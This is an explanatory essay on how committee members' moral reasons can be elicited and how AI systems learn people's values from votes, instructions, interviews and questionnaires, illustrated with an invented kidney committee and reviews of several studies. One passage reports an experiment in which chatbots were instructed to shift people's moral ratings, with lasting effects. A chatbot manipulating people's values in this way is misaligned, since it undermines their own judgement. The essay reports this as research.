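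It is difficult to collect good reports of members' reasons in a committee meeting. Members can't think aloud while debating, and what they say is partly meant to persuade their colleagues. By the end of the meeting, it is probably too late for an observer to get a good report about the first patient.

A questionnaire can ask for a reason seconds after each answer, or have respondents talk through the choice as they make it, as Keswani and colleagues did in their kidney interviews. The researcher can also test the reasons people give. If respondents say photographs influenced them, she can put photographs in a random half of the files and see whether the answers change. So questionnaires are better for getting an accurate report of what someone was thinking. But that report is about an imagined choice, and the same person might think about different things when choosing between real patients.

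The committee members could give their reasons as promptly as they would on a questionnaire, by each writing one down after every vote, before anyone opens the next file. If the social worker had done this all year, the observer would know much better whether she was thinking about the children when she voted, though perhaps not whether a photograph had made her think of them.

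## How complete can questioning make the reasons, and what does it change?

A note that a committee member writes right after a vote probably reflects what she had in mind fairly well, but it will be short. A reason such as "larger gain" may be true and still leave out much of what her decision depended on. An interviewer can ask for the rest, though the member may then start to reconsider the vote she is describing.

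### Why first answers leave things out

People forget some of their own reasons. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people to list their objectives for decisions that mattered to them. In all three studies, people left out nearly half of the objectives they later identified as relevant. They rated the missing objectives almost as important as those they had listed.

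People also leave things out because of how they understand the question. Anyone who answers "Why Daniel?" has to guess the rest of the question. It could mean "rather than Ruth", "rather than the man at the top of the list" or "rather than waiting for someone with a closer match". When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he famously answered, "because that's where the money is". That explains why he preferred banks to other targets, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything.

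Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people guess the unstated alternative behind a "why" question. They wrote 15 descriptions of everyday events, such as Sally opening a window, and divided 200 Americans into four groups. One group read "Why did Sally open the window?" and picked which of three alternatives the questioner had in mind. The other groups picked what might happen next, what was closest to what had happened, or what could have happened instead. Answers about what could have happened instead best predicted which alternative people thought the questioner had in mind, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what might happen next.

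In one version, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before Sally acts, a reader might expect Frank to do something. Once the reader knows that Sally opened the window, it is surprising that she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. So people seem to take a why-question to be about whatever is surprising in hindsight.

These weren't moral choices, and nobody had to explain them, but the result suggests what a committee member might omit when she explains a vote. If the committee nearly always chooses the patient who would gain the most years, she may mention only what was unusual about that patient, such as his wife's death in the spring. She would then be least likely to mention the factor that decides most cases. She may also omit anything Daniel and Ruth share, because it can't explain why Daniel got the kidney and Ruth didn't.

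A machine that asks why has to identify which contrast the person had in mind when answering. Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models, all well behind the best current ones. Llama-3.1-70B picked people's most common answer in 12 of the 15 cases, and GPT-5.2 did so in 10. A machine could avoid some of these mistakes by stating the contrast in its question.

The reasons people give can also depend on who is asking. *Telling what they want to know* reports an experiment in which students explained mass murders on a questionnaire from either a social scientist or a personality psychologist, and tailored their explanations to that researcher's interests. A committee member might likewise talk about survival rates to a doctor and fairness to a philosopher, and both answers could be true but incomplete.

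Finally, some reasons are embarrassing. Kunda (1990) reviewed evidence that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, provided they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. Suppose a member wants Daniel to have the kidney because he reminds her of her son. She will look for a better reason, and she'll find one because the case is close.

### Ways of filling the gaps

An interviewer can name the alternative in the question, then ask again with a different one. Asking "Why Daniel rather than Ruth?" should bring out the differences between the two, while asking "Why Daniel rather than keeping the kidney for someone else?" can bring out what they have in common.

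The interviewer can also change one fact at a time and ask whether the decision would stand. When the fact is a quantity, Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people to fill in a missing value that would make two patients equal. If a member says that Ruth would need to have waited nine years instead of six, the interviewer learns in one question roughly where the decision would change. The answer may not match the member's choices exactly. Research on economic preferences has found that people can weigh features differently when they fill in a value than when they choose.

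Prompting people from a list helps them remember reasons they would otherwise forget, though some lists work better than others. In Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, people named more objectives when they saw the names of categories, or when the researchers challenged them to do better and warned that important ones were missing. The quality of the objectives didn't suffer. Showing people sample objectives helped less. For the kidney committee, a heading such as "family" might therefore work better than an example such as "has young children", and it is less likely to suggest a particular reason.

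In a critical-incident interview, the interviewer asks an expert for one real case that she found difficult, goes through it in order, and stops at each decision to ask what she noticed, what else she considered and what would have changed her mind. The American psychologist John Flanagan developed the technique from research on aircrew in the Second World War, and Gary Klein and other psychologists later adapted it to draw out what experienced firefighters knew but rarely put into words. It suits experts who can't state their rules because the rules have become automatic with practice. But people pick memorable cases, which are often unusual, and may be describing them months later.

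Suppose a doctor on the invented committee has just voted for Daniel, and an observer asks her why. "He'd gain more years," she says. The observer asks why she didn't want to hold the kidney for another patient. "He never misses dialysis. I wouldn't give it to someone who did." She hadn't mentioned this because Ruth never misses dialysis either.

The observer asks the doctor to suppose that Daniel had no children. She thinks for a while and says she would have chosen Ruth. She says she would still have chosen Daniel if he had one child instead of two. If he had two children but no more years to gain than Ruth, she would have chosen Ruth, because Ruth has waited long enough.

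Next, the observer reads out some headings. At "medical history", the doctor remembers Ruth's donation to her brother and says, "That did bother me, but not enough." Finally, the observer asks about a past case that she found hard. She describes a father of three who would have gained far more than the other patient. She voted against him because the children lived with their mother and didn't depend on him. She adds that Daniel's children "have nobody else".

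| After | What the decision for Daniel depended on | What it outweighed |
|---|---|---|
| "Why Daniel?" | Larger gain | Longer wait |
| The contrast question | Larger gain, never misses dialysis | Longer wait |
| The changed facts | Larger gain, never misses dialysis, at least one child | Longer wait |
| The headings | The same | Longer wait, past donation |
| The past case | Larger gain, never misses dialysis, at least one child with nobody else to depend on | Longer wait, past donation |

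A learner that had only her first answer would have concluded too much from it, and might have given the next kidney to a childless patient who skips dialysis.

However, several of these answers are about cases that never happened. When the doctor says what she would have done if Daniel had no children, she is in effect answering a questionnaire, so her answer may differ from what she would really do. It may still be more reliable than an answer about two strangers on a form, because she has just made the real decision and has to imagine only one change, but this would need testing.

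Changing one fact at a time can also miss a factor entirely. Suppose either the larger gain or the children would have been enough for her to choose Daniel. Removing either one alone wouldn't change her decision, so the observer would conclude that neither mattered. The observer would have to remove both to discover the mistake. Ten factors have 1,024 possible combinations, too many for any interview to cover, so a reasonable compromise is to try pairs when no single change makes a difference.

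### Twenty interviews about kidneys

The kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues combined several of these techniques. The interviewer first asked which features of a patient should count and which shouldn't, then went through a list of nine and asked about any the participant hadn't mentioned. Next, a program created two patients who differed only in two features the participant considered relevant, so that each patient was favoured by one of them. After talking through that choice, the participant compared two more pairs of patients with full profiles.

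Three of the 20 participants brought up lifestyle, such as healthy habits, on their own. When the interviewer asked, eight others said that past smoking or drinking mattered. Counting only first answers would have missed those eight of the at least 11 participants who cared about lifestyle.

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules, which a weighted sum can't represent. For example, two thought that dependants mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it was too small.

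Six participants were unsure about their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds. Four changed an opinion they had already given. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of those four reconsidered whether dependants should count. Another had said that the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but later began to use it as a sign of quality of life.

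The interviewer may have supplied one of the rules. The interviewer told everyone at the start that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and four participants later treated waiting time as important only when it fell within that range. They might have used a different threshold, or none, if they hadn't heard the figure. But the figure is relevant, and a person who learns it has a good reason to care more about a patient who has waited six years.

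Keswani and colleagues learned less from general questions about how people decide than from the reasons people gave for particular choices. When asked the general questions, most participants said they gave each feature a weight but couldn't say exactly what the weights were. Many also mixed up the method they had used with the policy they would recommend. Keswani and colleagues accept that participants may also have relied on considerations they never mentioned.

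### When is a pool of reasons full?

People can also fill the gaps in one another's answers. On N-Reasons, a survey platform developed by the philosopher Peter Danielson and colleagues, respondents must support a yes, no or neutral answer with a reason. They can write their own, adopt one or more that earlier respondents wrote, or do both. The page shows how many votes each reason has.

A survey of 826 people about robots included a version of the trolley problem in which an automated train made the decision. Only 112 reasons received a vote from anyone other than their author, few enough for a researcher to read in an afternoon.

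The reasons changed how the votes could be interpreted. Only 37% of respondents said the train should turn, compared with 90% in an earlier study of the dilemma in which a human made the decision. The samples differed, but the reasons help explain the gap. Many respondents rejected the dilemma, saying there should be some way to stop the train. Others blamed the people on the tracks for being there. From the votes alone, a learner might have concluded that these respondents thought it wrong to sacrifice one person for five.

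A pool of reasons may be incomplete even when people stop adding to it. Adopting a reason is easier than writing one, so respondents may settle for the closest reason on the page. Danielson's team found that small groups could converge on one reason and produce no competing ones. A better test of completeness is to start several groups with empty pages, as N-Reasons did with groups of about 53 people. If groups that never saw one another's pages produce the same reasons, and another group adds nothing new, the pool is probably nearly complete.

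If one person in five would mention a certain reason, the chance of hearing it at least once in 14 independent interviews is 1 − 0.8^14, or about 96%. The share of people who would mention a reason can be smaller than the share who hold it. If one person in five holds the reason but only half of them think to mention it, the chance falls to 77%, and the researcher would need 29 interviews to get back above 95%.

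A researcher can also use the answers she already has to estimate how much is missing. The chance that the next reason will be new is roughly the number of reasons that have come up only once, divided by the total number given, counting repeats. The statistician I. J. Good credited this rule to Alan Turing. If 20 people have given 50 reasons, counting repeats, and five of those came up only once, the chance is about 10%. Neither calculation works on N-Reasons, because respondents there see one another's answers. No calculation of this kind can detect a reason that many people hold but nobody will admit to.

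Even a full pool of a group's reasons doesn't show which of them a particular vote depended on, although it would make a good list of prompts for the person who cast that vote.

### Who volunteers an explanation?

Many surveys add a box for people to explain their answers. According to *Please explain your response*, a guide to analysing these explanations, researchers often leave them unreported or analyse them without much structure.

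If explaining an answer is optional, some people are more likely to do it than others. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026), 2,159 people each judged two dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. One user, for instance, hadn't told a partner about being a millionaire. After giving a verdict, most participants saw how other users had voted, how certain those users seemed, or both. Everyone then answered again and could explain why they had kept or changed their answer.

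Explanations were optional, and participants wrote one 64% of the time, typically in about 20 words. Older people, women, people who decide intuitively and people with more intellectual humility (recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong) explained themselves more often. People with a rational decision-making style did so less often. A learner that relied on optional explanations would therefore get more information about some people's reasons than others'.

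A language model sorted the explanations into categories, and many fitted more than one. About 37% mentioned context, such as someone's intentions, 35% mentioned fairness, rights or responsibility, and 22% mentioned harm. Only 4% mentioned personal experience. The model also counted 60% as expressing moral conviction, but this is probably too high, because an expert who checked a sample agreed with fewer than half of those labels. Statements of conviction are of little use to a learner anyway, because a statement like "I'm sure about my answer" shows how confident someone is but doesn't identify a factor behind their answer.

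### What questioning does to a judgement

Chen and colleagues also had a control group sort each dilemma by topic before answering again. In this group, 5.3% of answers weakened, meaning that the person changed their verdict or became less confident. Showing people how others had voted, without any arguments, raised this to 15.9%. Among those who learned that they were in the minority, it was 27.3%. N-Reasons displays votes beside the reasons, so some of its respondents may have followed the majority rather than the arguments.

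Just writing down reasons seems to have little effect on people's opinions, at least in politics. Blumenau (2024), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the UK about six political issues and had half of them write down their reasons before giving their opinions. On average, this did not make their opinions more stable over time or less polarised.

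If people form opinions by adding up whichever reasons come to mind, thinking of more reasons should have made their opinions steadier. The result fits better with Haidt's view that the reasons come after the opinion. But most people have heard arguments about taxes for years and may never have considered who should get a kidney. Their views on kidneys may be easier to change, as they were for the two participants who reconsidered dependants. But those interviews had no control group, so they might have changed their minds without the question.

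Conversation can have a larger effect when one side is trying to persuade. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. For another four acts, they talked with a different chatbot about non-moral matters.

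| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Non-moral conversation | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The changes after the persuasive conversations were statistically significant, and people rated the two chatbots as equally convincing. But the experiment doesn't show that neutral questions would have the same effect. To test that, Teng and colleagues would have needed a third chatbot that asked about the moral issue without taking a side.

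The persuasive chatbot also always argued towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way when measured again, even without any intervention (regression to the mean). The non-moral conversations covered acts with both high and low ratings, so upward and downward movements could have cancelled out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean as the explanation.

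An interviewer can persuade members of a kidney committee without meaning to. Suppose she asks everyone who votes for a parent, "Would you still choose him if he had no children?", but never questions a vote for the patient who has waited longest. Members may start to feel that she disapproves of favoring parents. She could reduce this risk by questioning both kinds of vote equally closely.

### Is the new judgement distorted or improved?

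Suppose that by the end of her interview, the doctor thinks she should have voted for Ruth. One view is that the observer has spoiled the evidence, because asking the questions changed the opinion the observer was trying to learn.

This assumes that the doctor had a settled judgement before the interview. *Constructive Alignment* describes asking for a preference as one of the interactions that help to create it. For example, people rate a medical treatment more highly when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. The doctor's original vote may also have depended on how a colleague presented the two files.

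Others, however, think questioning can improve a judgement. Danielson's team designed N-Reasons with the ideal of reflective equilibrium in mind, a state in which someone has adjusted her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together. On N-Reasons, this would mean choosing an answer after considering everyone else's answers and reasons. Keswani and colleagues also think discussion could be desirable if it gives a better picture of people's final preferences. *Constructive Alignment* points out that societies already accept some deliberate shaping of what people want, including moral education and treatment for addiction.

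But a change of mind after reflection isn't necessarily an improvement. Checking whether the new judgement lasts doesn't help much, because the effects of the persuasive chatbot were still there after two weeks. Chen and colleagues say their experiment can't show whether the revised judgements were better justified.

The reason the doctor changed her mind seems a better guide to which judgement the machine should prefer. If she had forgotten Ruth's donation and the heading reminded her of it, the machine should probably prefer her new judgement, because it takes account of a fact she considers relevant. But the machine shouldn't prefer it if she gave way because the observer kept bringing up Daniel's children. The observer can ask her which happened, although people aren't always right about what influenced them.

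She can also test whether the order of her questions affects the members' views by asking half of them about Daniel's advantages first and the other half about Ruth's first. If the two halves end up with clearly different views, the order is probably responsible. With only seven members, she would need to repeat this over many cases.

The original judgement remains useful even if the new one is better, because only the original can show what the vote depended on. It may also predict the doctor's next vote if she soon forgets the interview. But it can go out of date. In the follow-up to the kidney questionnaires, Keswani and colleagues found that their models made more errors over time for people whose answers were unstable. The observer should therefore ask the doctor for her view both before and after the questions, and keep both answers and the questions themselves.

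## What happens when an AI system learns from the same people in different ways?

An AI system could learn about a committee member from her votes, her questionnaire answers or an interview. Researchers can compare these sources by giving a system one kind of evidence at a time about the same people and checking how well it predicts what they choose or say next. Several recent experiments have done this with language models, though the most direct comparison is about money rather than morality.

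### Lottery choices and written instructions

For *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The lotteries offered different chances of winning different amounts. Participants then looked back at their choices while writing instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs themselves.

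Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's first 13 choices and another copy her instructions. Each copy then predicted her later choices. Her bonus depended on one randomly drawn decision, either her own or an agent's, so she had a reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions.

| What the AI received | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
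| The person's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices over instructions was small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder pairs, but two from easy pairs, in which one lottery was clearly better, reached only 68%.

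The AI-written instructions did about as well as the choices, which suggests that people's own instructions did worse mostly because of their wording, not because words can't convey this kind of preference. The AI-written instructions were also more than six times as long, so some of the shortfall may reflect how much effort people made, since they had to spend only a minute on the task. But an AI doesn't always write better instructions, as those written by GPT-5.4 predicted no better than people's own.

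Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Each agent made only 13 predictions per person, so one lucky guess could move someone from one group to another. But the advantage of choices was larger among people whose choices broke the standard theory of rational choice. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair only divides both chances by four, so according to the theory they should prefer the same prize each time. Participants could show up to four such patterns. Among those who showed none, choices had no significant advantage. Each additional pattern lowered the accuracy of instructions by 4.1 percentage points and that of choices by 2.6.

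Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. If the same is true of moral judgements, instructions might work worst for people like the kidney interviewees who used thresholds and exceptions.

Participants couldn't reliably tell which method suited them. They had to choose one of the two agents to decide for them, and among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% chose it, which is not significantly better than guessing. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, so the problem was that they misjudged which agent was more accurate. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on each committee member to know whether a machine would learn more from her votes or her written rules.

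### When choices and instructions conflict

The two Claude agents made different predictions in 25% of cases. When the researchers gave Claude both the choices and the instructions, it followed the instructions in 67% of those cases. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions in 49% of the cases where its own two agents differed.

In the published figures, the agents' accuracy differed by about 3.4 percentage points. All of that difference must come from the quarter of cases where they disagreed, so the choices gave the correct prediction in about 57% of those cases and the instructions in about 43%. Claude usually followed the instructions in these conflicts, even though they were slightly more likely to be wrong.

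Ellis and Huang think this fits a difference in training, because Anthropic's methods emphasize users' stated goals more than OpenAI's do. That is possible, but a comparison of two models can't establish the cause. Following the instructions isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone may write down a rule precisely because she wants the agent to keep to it when she wouldn't.

The experiment's score can't reflect this, because it counts a prediction as correct only if it matches what the person chose. An AI could therefore score well by predicting choices that people regret, like the social worker's votes for parents. A choice in a lottery affects nobody else, so there is usually less reason to treat it as a lapse.

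These choices also came from an online survey. They had real payments attached, but participants weren't observed taking risks in ordinary life. The experiment compares making choices with describing them, so it doesn't show whether a machine would learn more from watching a committee than from sending it a questionnaire.

Choices can have the same advantage when nothing is at stake. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people compare imagined situations in which they might want an AI to help them write something. When asked what mattered, people ranked urgency first, but it had no detectable influence on their choices. The effort of composing the text had the most influence. Systems based on what people said mattered predicted 57.7% of choices, and systems based on their other choices predicted 61.3%. Both experiments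 tested the systems on choices, which probably gave an advantage to those that had learned from choices.

### Asking questions instead of requesting instructions

An AI could ask people about things they leave out of their instructions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 388 people and three tasks, including predicting when someone would think it ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Some participants wrote a short paragraph about their views. Others spent five minutes answering questions from GPT-4, which then predicted their judgements of new cases.

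The questions could raise cases that few people would think to mention in a paragraph. One participant had to say whether stealing the bread was ethical if she could afford it but the shop was closed. She said it wasn't, because breaking in would damage the shop.

Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in all three tasks, though the moral task had too few participants to rule out chance. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing. Paragraphs can fall short by leaving out things the writer would accept. For example, in a task about which email addresses a website should accept, one person wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

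Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions had changed people's views. People who had talked to GPT-4 judged the test cases much as people who had written paragraphs did. But with only 20 to 30 people using each method, a modest change would have been hard to detect.

An AI can also put someone's views into words. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read a person's past ratings and describe the values behind them. Another model used the description to predict further ratings. In four large datasets, which included political opinions and judgements about hate speech, the descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. They usually predicted better than facts such as age and sex, except for political opinions, where party affiliation helped a lot. The original ratings predicted best,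 but a person can read a description of her values and say what is wrong with it.

### Correcting the machine's guesses

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested whether such corrections help in *From Weights to Words*. They recruited 450 people to judge everyday moral dilemmas and 449 to choose films. The options in a realistic dilemma differ in many ways. To find the differences most likely to matter, the researchers had a language model list reasons someone might have for choosing each option, then condense them into ten considerations, such as moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. The system inferred each person's weights for these considerations from 20 choices, using the same pairwise comparison model as the kidney questionnaires.

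Restricting the system to these considerations improved its predictions by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with using ten random dimensions. So a language model's general knowledge of people's reasons was useful even before anyone had given their own.

After each choice, two of the three groups saw three statements about what the system had inferred, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could keep or remove each statement, and the other could change its strength on a five-step scale. Nobody wrote explanations in their own words, so the experiment tests reactions to the system's wording.

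The table shows, in percentage points, how much this feedback improved predictions compared with using the same people's choices alone. The improvement depends on how much weight the system gives feedback relative to choices. The researchers used one weight during the experiment, and later tuned the weight on some participants and tested it on others.

| Feedback | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, original | Films, tuned | Films, original |
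|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Change the strength | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

With tuning, every change was statistically significant except the one of −0.7. With the original settings, only the gain of 1.8 was significant. The tuned results are a fair test because the system never tuned its settings on the people it was tested on. However, a hospital would need a pilot study to find the right settings for its own committee.

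Feedback helped less as the system saw more choices, so it should be more useful to a kidney committee, which has few choices to learn from, than to an online platform, which has many.

Participants who kept or removed statements about films preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one based on their choices alone, even though it predicted their choices no better. A committee member's approval of a machine's summary of her norms is therefore weak evidence that the machine will decide as she would.

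The moral question, which action was "more ethical or understandable", was also ambiguous, because people can understand an action that they think is wrong. The planned tests didn't examine whether reading "You prioritize moral integrity" influenced how people judged the next dilemma.

### Simulations built from long interviews

An interview can cover much more of a person's life than a few statements about each choice can. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and views on society, with follow-up questions. Participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later.

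In the current version of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 imitates each participant using different kinds of information about them. The table shows how often it gave the same answer as the participant on a general social survey. It never saw the participant's answer to the question it was predicting.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
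| Facts such as age, sex and political orientation | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Interviews and surveys were equally useful overall, but interviews were better for predicting answers about work, religion and well-being, while surveys were better for predicting attitudes. Much of the interview was unnecessary for prediction, since removing a random 80% of the transcript reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

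The study's first version became known for a higher figure, 85% for simulations built from interviews. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure gives the simulations' accuracy as a percentage of people's consistency with their own answers, not the share of all answers predicted correctly. The measure is reasonable but easy to misread. In the current version, giving the most common answer every time would score about 75% on it.

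Later tests of simulations built from surveys have had similar results. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that simulations built from the Twin-2K-500 dataset predicted people's answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. But the simulations reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

The economic games are closer to moral conduct than a survey is. In one, a player decides how much money to share with someone else. In another, the player decides whether to contribute to a common fund. Knowing more about a person didn't improve predictions of these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for simulations that had only demographic facts and 0.29 for those that also had the interview and surveys. Guessing the group's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's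 own repeated choices differed from their first ones by 0.21, so there was room for improvement.

The simulations chose the option that earned the most money more often than people did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake, so they propose adding records of observed behaviour. The language model's assumptions about how people play may also be at fault. Training a smaller model on other participants' choices cut the error to 0.24, but that model gave nearly everyone the same answer.

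Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, though their paper reports that the interviews didn't improve predictions in the games.

### Predicting a change of mind

A machine that has learned someone's views also needs to predict how they would change with the facts. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tests this with questionnaires and interviews with 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning. A chatbot asked participants to think aloud about their reasons. Language models then had to infer participants' current views, such as whether more accurate technology counted for or against surveillance cameras. They also had to predict how new information, such as footage being kept for only two days, would change a person's opinion and the importance of their reasons.

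The best systems inferred about 78% of people's current views correctly. When people answered again two weeks later, 85% of their answers matched their first ones. The systems did much worse at predicting changes in views, reaching 69% at best, compared with 86% for people's own repeated answers. The human figures come from only 13 people, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind today's best.

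GPT-4o had the most difficulty predicting that an opinion would change. On healthcare, it correctly predicted whether someone's opinion would change only 49% of the time, but it predicted the direction of a change correctly 89% of the time. Longer interviews helped little, as accuracy in predicting changes stayed within about one percentage point of its level after five questions and answers.

GPT-4o inferred 75% of people's current views when given an interview with them about the same topic, but only 59% when the interview was about a different topic, which was no better than with demographic facts alone. If the same is true of kidney committee members, an interview about waiting time might help a model very little in predicting how a member would judge a heavy drinker.

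All these answers are self-reports. When a participant said how shorter storage of footage would affect her opinion, she was predicting her own reaction to a policy that nobody had introduced.

### The missing experiment

The studies differ in whether they involved moral questions and whether anything depended on people's answers.

| Study | What the AI learned from | What it had to predict | Moral question? | Real stakes? |
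|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and Huang | Choices or written instructions | Choices between lotteries | No | Yes |
| Li, Tamkin and colleagues | Answers to questions or a written paragraph | Judgements about stealing bread, among other tasks | In one task | No |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Choices, with or without feedback | Judgements about dilemmas, choices of films | In one experiment | No |
| Park and colleagues | Interviews, surveys or both | Survey answers, choices in games | In part | In the games |
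| Li, Mo and colleagues | Interviews and questionnaires | Opinions about policies | In part | No |

The games come closest to combining the two, because sharing money with a stranger is at least partly a moral choice. But the main simulations learned from what people said about themselves, not from what they had done in earlier games. None of these studies observed moral conduct in a real setting and compared what a machine learned from the conduct alone with what it learned when people also answered questions about their conduct.

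To compare these ways of learning, an observer could follow several kidney committees for a year. In half of them, she would ask each member for a reason straight after every vote. She would only observe the other half, to check whether asking for reasons changed how people voted. One copy of an AI would learn only from the questioned committees' votes, and another from their votes and reasons. Both copies would then predict the next year's votes. She would also need to ask members which of those votes they thought were right.

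The experiment would have to be large. Suppose reasons improved predictions by 3.4 percentage points, the same as the difference between choices and instructions in the lottery experiment, and the two copies again disagreed in a quarter of cases. The observer would need about 1,700 votes to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A seven-member committee that allocates 40 kidneys a year casts 280 votes a year, so it would take about six years to provide enough, and probably longer because members who have just heard the same discussion don't vote independently.

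## How can the two kinds of evidence be combined?

A committee casts few votes, and these may never include the rare cases. Questionnaires provide many more answers, but the answers may not match what the members do. Transport economists had the same problem when studying travellers, and around 1990 they developed a way to combine both kinds of evidence in one model.

### Shared weights, separate noise

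*Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (Ben-Akiva and Morikawa, 1990) proposed joint estimation, which fits a single model to people's actual choices and their stated intentions while allowing for biases and random errors in the stated intentions. *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada) later applied this method to a rail operator that wanted to win over bus and car travellers by running more trains with high-grade carriages. Only four of the 26 daily trains had such carriages, and those four were always full, so records of past trips couldn't show how many travellers more of these trains would attract. Researchers could survey people about having 13 such trains a day, but people might exaggerate how readily they would switch.

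For the kidney committee, the two formulas would be:

Real vote: ln [P(Daniel) ÷ P(Ruth)] = S + R

Questionnaire answer: ln [P(Daniel) ÷ P(Ruth)] = μ × (S + Q)

S, the part that votes and answers share, is the same weighted sum of differences in years gained and years waited as in the kidney questionnaires.

R covers influences that act only on real votes, such as a surgeon arguing for her own patient. Q covers influences that act only on answers, and any features that appear only in the questionnaire. If the answers are noisier than the votes, the scale μ is below 1, which pulls the probabilities towards 50%. A program fits both formulas together to all the votes and answers.

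Suppose no patient in a year of votes had donated an organ, but some patients in the questionnaire had. Fitting a model to each set of evidence separately shows what the joint model would do with them.

| Weight | Votes | Questionnaire | Questionnaire ÷ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year of life gained | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Each year waited | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Past donation | No cases | 0.40 | 0.80 |

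The first two questionnaire weights are half the size of the weights from real votes, so μ is 0.5. The members answer less consistently than they vote, but they make the same trade-off between waiting and years gained. Dividing the donation's questionnaire weight by 0.5 puts it on the same scale as the real votes, where a donation counts for as much as four years of waiting.

Daniel would again gain ten more years than Ruth, who has waited four years longer and once gave a kidney to her brother. Without the donation, the formula gives 0.4, or a 60% chance that a member chooses Daniel, as before. Subtracting 0.8 for the donation gives −0.4, or a 40% chance. A researcher who forgot to rescale the donation would subtract only 0.4 and predict an even split.

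### What the extra term can't settle

Suppose that on the questionnaire, but not in real votes, the members also favour whichever patient has waited longer, by a fixed 0.6 after rescaling. This bonus belongs in Q. If Ruth had never donated a kidney, the formula for real votes would give Daniel 60%. Adding Ruth's bonus for waiting longer would lower that to 45%, so a machine that kept the bonus would give the kidney to Ruth.

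The model can't show whether the bonus should be kept. The members may have wanted to sound impartial on the form, or they may sincerely believe in the bonus but give in during meetings. Both explanations predict the same votes and the same answers, so collecting more votes or answers wouldn't help.

Morikawa and colleagues wanted to forecast trips, so they kept the survey's weight for high-grade carriages, which the forecast needed, and dropped its general leanings for or against each form of transport. Their model predicted about 290,000 extra rail trips a year, raising rail's share from 73.5% to 77.4%. A hospital that wants to know what its members think is right has no such rule for deciding which terms to keep. The weight for past donation also comes only from the questionnaire, but no vote has yet tested it, whereas the votes conflict with the bonus for waiting.

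### Do votes and answers share their weights?

The method needs some features that vary in both sets of evidence, and it assumes that people give those features the same relative weights in both. The kidney example meets this assumption because both ratios were 0.5. If the questionnaire weight for waiting had been 0.15, the ratios would have been 0.5 and 0.75, and no single μ would have fitted both features.

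With real data, a researcher can use the Swait-Louviere test to check whether separate weights fit significantly better than shared ones. If they do, SurveyEngine's software guide *RP/SP joint estimation in Apollo* advises against combining the data. That seems too strict, since a researcher can let one weight differ and share the others.

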